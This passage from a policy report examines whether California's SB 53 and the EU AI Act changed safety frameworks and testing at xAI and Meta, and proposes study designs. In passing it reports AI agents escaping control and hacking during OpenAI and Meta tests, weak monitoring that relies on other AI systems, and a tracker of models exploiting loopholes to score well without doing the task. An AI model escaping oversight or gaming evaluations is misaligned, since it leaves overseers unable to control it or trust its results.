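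Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, raised the same doubts about compliance at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) were still advising California, in *Trust but Verify*, on basic choices such as which companies the law should cover and how to sort incident reports.

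The lawsuit against OpenAI could lead the weakest developers to monitor their agents either more closely or less. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and let in outside investigators, with limits on what they could examine, and it then became the first defendant. A company that monitors its agents less would have less to admit. But the state treats OpenAI's failure to notice the escape as a separate fault, which makes not looking riskier. Weak monitoring is unlikely to be OpenAI's problem alone. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts telling a model how to behave.

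### What a regulator's silence shows

None of the steps in the table concerns a weak developer's handling of catastrophic risk, unless the EU's unnamed recipients include one. How strongly this suggests that these companies are complying depends on how often regulators announce the violations they find.

A year without public action by the attorney general is stronger evidence that a company complied with SB 53 if he pursues most violations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a company broke the law this year. If the attorney general publicly pursues 80% of violations and never accuses the innocent, a year without public action cuts that chance to about 12%. If he pursues only 10%, it falls only to 37.5%. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth in 2026. The attorney general's office announced its investigations of xAI's images and the Hugging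 Face attack, but it would not say whether it was looking into GPT-5.3-Codex.

Incident reports are even less public. Developers and members of the public can file them through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the state may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but that they are exempt from public-records requests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports, if any, xAI has filed.

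The first yearly summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymous, so it won't show whether any particular company reported an incident. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the summary could omit all of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control if they all fell below the threshold.

The absence of public enforcement in Europe before August 2026 meant almost nothing, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Since then, the strongest enforcement step publicly known has been a request for information, which the Commission can send to a company it does not suspect of breaking the rules.

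It is very likely that no developer had paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. California can impose one only through a lawsuit, and Attorney General Bonta has publicised his actions against AI companies, but no suit seeking that penalty had come to light by then.

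## Whether the laws caused the changes

Three changes at the companies the laws most clearly cover need explaining. xAI revised its safety framework on the eve of SB 53 and rewrote it six months later. Meta replaced its framework with a much fuller one. It also reported far more testing of Muse Spark than of Llama 4. The laws caused these changes only if the two companies would not have made them anyway. There are four plausible accounts of the laws' role, and each has to be weighed against other things that changed in the same period, such as xAI's owner and the capability of Meta's models.

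### The laws did it

The best evidence for the laws is how xAI treated its deadlines.

| Deadline | Who set it | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: first frameworks due | Companies, at the Seoul summit | xAI published a draft on 10 February; Meta published its first framework in early 2025 |
| May 2025: xAI's finished framework due | xAI | xAI published it on 20 August, more than three months late |
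| 2 August 2025: European duties begin | EU | xAI's finished framework came 18 days later |
| 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect | California | xAI revised its framework two days before; Meta replaced its own on 7 April |
| 2 August 2026: European fines become possible | EU | xAI's next version took effect 33 days before |

xAI missed its own deadline by months and met California's with two days to spare. The wording changed with the dates. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) reprints California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the version of June 2026 uses the EU Code's list of risks instead. A general change of attitude inside the company would hardly have produced a Californian text in December and a European one in June.

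The laws may also have prevented a decline. In the same months, the leading companies were weakening their pledges to pause, and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Without the laws, xAI, which had missed its own deadline, might have let its framework lapse too. The laws could therefore have helped even if its score stayed flat or fell, though nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without them.

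However, dates and wording are evidence only about documents. The case that the laws changed testing is weaker, because xAI was already publishing model cards on release day in September 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53.

### Promises turned into law

On another account, company practice shaped the laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include duties to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The strictest state bills failed, and the ones that became law "mirror industrial practice". In July 2025, California's legislators added to SB 53 a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final text. If legislators kept only the duties that large companies would accept, it is unsurprising that those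 companies met them.

On this account, SB 53 should have changed little in a framework that already existed, and at xAI it did change little at first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, counting a change as material if, for example, it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. Of the 43 commitments in xAI's August 2025 framework, 39 reached the December version without a material change. xAI altered the other four and added five. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the counts could be off by a few.

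Earlier voluntary promises show how much companies do without a law. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion. The average company met 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%.

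Meta met 67%, tied with Amazon for fifth place. It therefore kept its voluntary promises fairly well before either law applied, and some of its later improvement would probably have come anyway. (xAI made no commitments to the White House.) But Meta was among the 11 companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, which SB 53 now requires large developers to describe. Some of these zeros may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to advertise their defences.

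The study also shows the risk of comparing companies that sign an agreement with companies that don't. The seven firms that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that signatories of the EU Code tend to score slightly higher on Stanford's transparency index. The Code may likewise have attracted companies that were already more open.

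This account explains the first frameworks well, but it doesn't explain why xAI rewrote so much of its framework in 2026.

### New documents, old conduct

A more pessimistic account is that the laws changed what companies write but not what they do, or even gave them a reason to promise less. Zhu found that xAI materially changed 34 of the 48 commitments in its December framework when it wrote the June one, weakening or dropping 24 and strengthening 10. It also added 10 new ones. A company trying only to comply has little reason to keep a promise in its framework that the law doesn't require and that a regulator might enforce.

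Microsoft is not one of the weakest developers, but it provides an unusually direct example of a company citing regulation as the reason for a change, in this case a weakening. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Its 2026 revision lengthened the interval to twelve months, and its list of changes explains that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, so the new interval is the longest that law allows.

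The two known decisions about releases have other likely causes. California's attorney general used older state laws to demand that xAI stop the sexual images, and Meta's delay of a Muse model may have followed the escape of its own agents during a test. Outsiders also have few ways to find out whether a company follows its framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standard outside audits are lacking.

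Meta's testing of Muse Spark went well beyond paperwork, and it is the main evidence against this pessimistic account. The account therefore fits xAI much better than Meta.

### Too early to tell

The Summer 2026 Index uses evidence only up to 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the European Commission could issue fines. xAI's latest framework took effect 27 days after that cutoff.

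The timing is worse for xAI than those dates suggest, because the reviewers graded a framework and a model that both dated from 2025. Of the two companies that SB 53 is most likely to cover, the reviewers had newer ones only for Meta. Any evidence in the Index about how SB 53 affected the documents closest to it therefore comes from Meta alone.

Safety work can also take a long time to reach a released model. xAI says it began training Grok 4 about ten months before release and Grok 4.1 about six months before. Some safeguards, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, have to be in place when training starts. If xAI had begun work on such a safeguard the day SB 53 took effect, the first model with it would, on similar timelines, have been released between July and November 2026, after the cutoff.

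But five months is long enough to judge whether xAI and Meta met SB 53's requirement to publish a framework, because the requirement applied from the law's first day and writing a framework takes weeks. It is too short to judge changes in training or the effect of enforcement, and anyone who argues for waiting should say which of these they are waiting for and when they would stop.

Some of the best measures are very new, including the security company Gray Swan's tracker of how models behave as agents. One set of 25 scenarios measured how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Whitehead reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker has no edition from before either law, so it can't show their effect. It could be a baseline for New York's law, which applies from January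 2027.

### What else changed

The Seoul commitments are the best single explanation for the first frameworks. Companies that signed them in May 2024 promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and xAI's draft is dated the day that summit opened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year and before SB 53 was in force.

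But Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise and had published no framework 16 months after the deadline. Two of the four weak developers that made the promise kept it. The signatories also set no deadline for revising a framework, so the Seoul promise explains little of what xAI and Meta did in 2026.

Even the first frameworks were not purely voluntary. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, that August, but the governor vetoed it in September. A company drafting a framework that winter had good reason to expect a legal duty eventually.

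Companies sometimes act before a law takes effect, as xAI did two days before SB 53. But if any earlier change counts, supporters could credit a law with anything a company did before or after it. A testable version of the idea would predict that companies make changes shortly before a deadline and on the points the law names. xAI's December revision fits that prediction. Meta's framework does not, because it came 96 days after SB 53 took effect and one day before Meta released Muse Spark. SB 53 covers a developer once it begins training a model above the compute threshold, so Muse Spark might have first brought Meta under the law. Even then, Meta's duty would have begun when training did, well before the framework came out in April.

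**More capable models.** Muse Spark explains Meta's timing better than SB 53 does. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high" level for biological and chemical risk, and the framework that Meta replaced the day before release ruled out releasing such a model. Although SB 53 gave Meta no reason to loosen that rule, Meta had a finished model that it could not release under it.

The extra testing fits the same explanation. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Meta could not rule this out a year later and did much the same. However, xAI reported in 2025 that Grok 4 scored nearly three times as well as human experts on a virology test, and its framework has since become vaguer. More dangerous models seem to prompt more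 care mainly at companies that already have staff whose job is to respond to the danger.

**New owners and leaders.** SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, between the December and June frameworks. By July, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was using the name SpaceXAI. The Future of Life Institute sent out its survey on 20 April, and for the first time xAI did not answer. A new owner's lawyers and priorities could explain both the missing response and the rewritten framework.

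Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, who became Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer approves releases under the new framework. Meta therefore got a new leader, a new line of models and a new framework in less than a year, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

Bad publicity explains some of the fastest responses. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 only after reporters wrote that it was missing, and it restricted sexual images after an international outcry and the attorney general's letter. Neither episode explains the rewritten frameworks, which cover different risks.

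**Customers and investors.** A bank or a government buying a model might insist on seeing safety tests, and so might an investor worried about lawsuits. The White House study suggests that markets instead reward companies for reporting what their models can do. All 16 companies did so, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only two shared safety information with the government. Buyers' demands may still have caused the changes at xAI and Meta, but there is little evidence that they did.

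In 2026 the US government made the strongest public interventions in model releases. On 12 June it barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. These measures applied to leading companies, but one federal initiative included xAI. CSIS reports that, after Mythos alarmed officials in April, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft to evaluate their models before release.

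SB 53 does not require a company to give the government a model to test. If xAI has done this, that is a clearer change in how it prepares releases than anything in its frameworks, and the federal government is a more likely cause than the law. The agreement alone doesn't show that a test took place, and xAI's card for Grok 4.5, published in July, doesn't name a safety tester.

On 29 September xAI, Meta and four other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside assessments and reports to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that these voluntary commitments go little further than existing ones. But an outside assessment of its safety practices would be a real advance for xAI. A rater who finds one in 2027 will have to consider the accord, as well as the laws, as a possible cause.

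Safety raters hope to change the companies they grade. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which companies often respond to public assessment, especially if their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's survey properly for the first time in 2026 and its score rose, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell. If the ratings put pressure on both companies, it worked only on Meta. The ratings are also awkward evidence about the laws, because they may themselves change companies' behaviour, and a researcher would need to rule that out as a cause.

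### Disclosure laws in other industries

Researchers have tested disclosure laws in other industries with many more firms. In 1996 the US Congress required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers several hundred suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. It estimates that having to mail the reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

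A disclosure law can work even if the information is already public. A 2010 US law required mine owners registered with the financial regulator to include their safety records, which were already public, in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with other mines. Injuries fell by 13% and citations for safety violations by 11%. This weakens the argument that SB 53 can't have mattered because companies already published frameworks. Managers may treat known information differently when they have to report it to investors and face legal liability for it.

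Research on restaurant hygiene grades is a reason for caution about crediting the laws. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display the grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found no effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, and illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had changed nothing. The comparison of xAI and Meta with the Chinese companies has a similar weakness, because the Chinese companies' scores were unusually high in the edition just before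 SB 53.

A disclosure law can improve companies' reports more than their conduct. American factories, for example, must publish their own estimates of the toxic chemicals they release. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these estimates with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported.

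AI developers have no equivalent of the air monitors. Water suppliers and mine owners also had to disclose results that anyone could compare, such as violations and injuries. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose its own plan and summarise tests it chose itself, so a customer can't easily tell whether xAI's "acceptable" risk is larger than Meta's "moderate" one. The gains in Massachusetts are therefore an optimistic guide to what California can expect.

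### Three better tests

**Comparing the texts with the statute.** Zhu sorted changes by whether they strengthened or weakened a commitment. With one more step the same method could test the influence of a law:

1. List the topics that SB 53 says a framework must address, and fix the list before reading any framework.
2. Remove dates and company names from every version, and have two people mark each commitment as on or off the list.
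3. Count the material changes on listed and unlisted topics in each revision.
4. Do the same for companies that SB 53 doesn't cover.

Suppose that 40% (an invented figure) of the commitments in xAI's August framework concern listed topics. If the law had no influence on the December revision, about three or four of the revision's nine material changes should concern those topics. Seven or more would occur by chance only about once in 40 times, so a count that high would suggest that the law shaped the text. A researcher could then test the June revision against the topics of the EU Code.

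This would show whether a law influenced a document, but not whether the company changed its testing. The nine changes are also not nine independent pieces of evidence, because one lawyer could have made them all together. Zhu compared all the traced revisions before and after 1 January 2026. Companies weakened, moved or removed 78% of the commitments they materially changed before that date and 72% of those they changed afterwards, but Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

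Comparison companies are also hard to find. Naver, a South Korean company that revised its framework in 2026, would be a natural choice if it is below California's threshold. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that South Korea's own AI law gained a binding enforcement decree on 22 January 2026.

A researcher could estimate a law's effect by comparing the safety practices it requires with those it doesn't at the same company. A new leader or a more capable model should affect both kinds, while a law should mainly affect the ones it requires. The researcher could list ten practices that SB 53 requires and ten that it doesn't, such as independent audits, trials with human volunteers and a board veto over releases. Suppose that Meta followed four of the required practices and three of the others before the law, and nine and six afterwards.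 (These figures are also invented.) If other causes added three practices to each list, the law accounts for the remaining two of the five added to the required list.

This design accounts for Meta changing its leader, models and framework at nearly the same time. Its weakness is that California's legislators dropped unpopular duties, such as outside evaluation, and kept those that companies were readier to accept. The required practices might therefore have improved faster than the others even without a law, which would make SB 53 look more effective than it was. The design could also understate the law's effect if staff whom Meta hired for compliance also improved practices that the law leaves out.

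Outside testing shows how hard it would be to draw up the lists. SB 53 requires Meta only to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, so the eight it named for Muse Spark seem to have some general cause. But the EU Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators in most cases, and Meta has to satisfy the same regulator in its own way. A practice that SB 53 does not require may therefore still be a response to another law. The design would also test each company separately, so finding that SB 53 affected Meta would not show that it affected xAI.

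**Comparing companies on either side of a threshold.** Companies just above and just below a legal threshold should be similar in most respects, but the law binds only those above it. The study of Massachusetts water suppliers used a size threshold in this way. For AI, the European threshold of 10^25 operations is the most promising, because Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai may all be close to it. A researcher would compare how much testing improved after August 2025 at several companies on each side.

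The first obstacle is that outsiders don't know which side of the threshold a company is on. The Commission is better placed to know, because providers must notify it when they reach the threshold, and it could publish an anonymised comparison. The second is that companies choose how much compute to use, so one that wants to avoid the duties can stay just below the threshold. The result would also apply only to companies near the threshold, and xAI is far above it.

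The main obstacle is the small number of companies. The weakest developers' scores have typically moved up or down by about 0.45 points between editions of the Index. If those movements follow a bell curve, a study would need nearly 80 companies on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 points, or one grade step. With three companies on each side, the law would have to raise scores by about one and a half letter grades to have the same chance of being detected.

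Six companies form 15 possible pairs. Even if xAI and Meta had both improved more than Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, a pair picked at random would be xAI and Meta one time in 15, or 6.7%. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they rule out chance, so a comparison of these six companies could not meet the standard, however clear the result or refined the method. Researchers often solve this problem by comparing places where laws start on different dates. New York's law applies from 2027 and the audits in Illinois begin in 2028, but both states regulate largely the same few companies as California.
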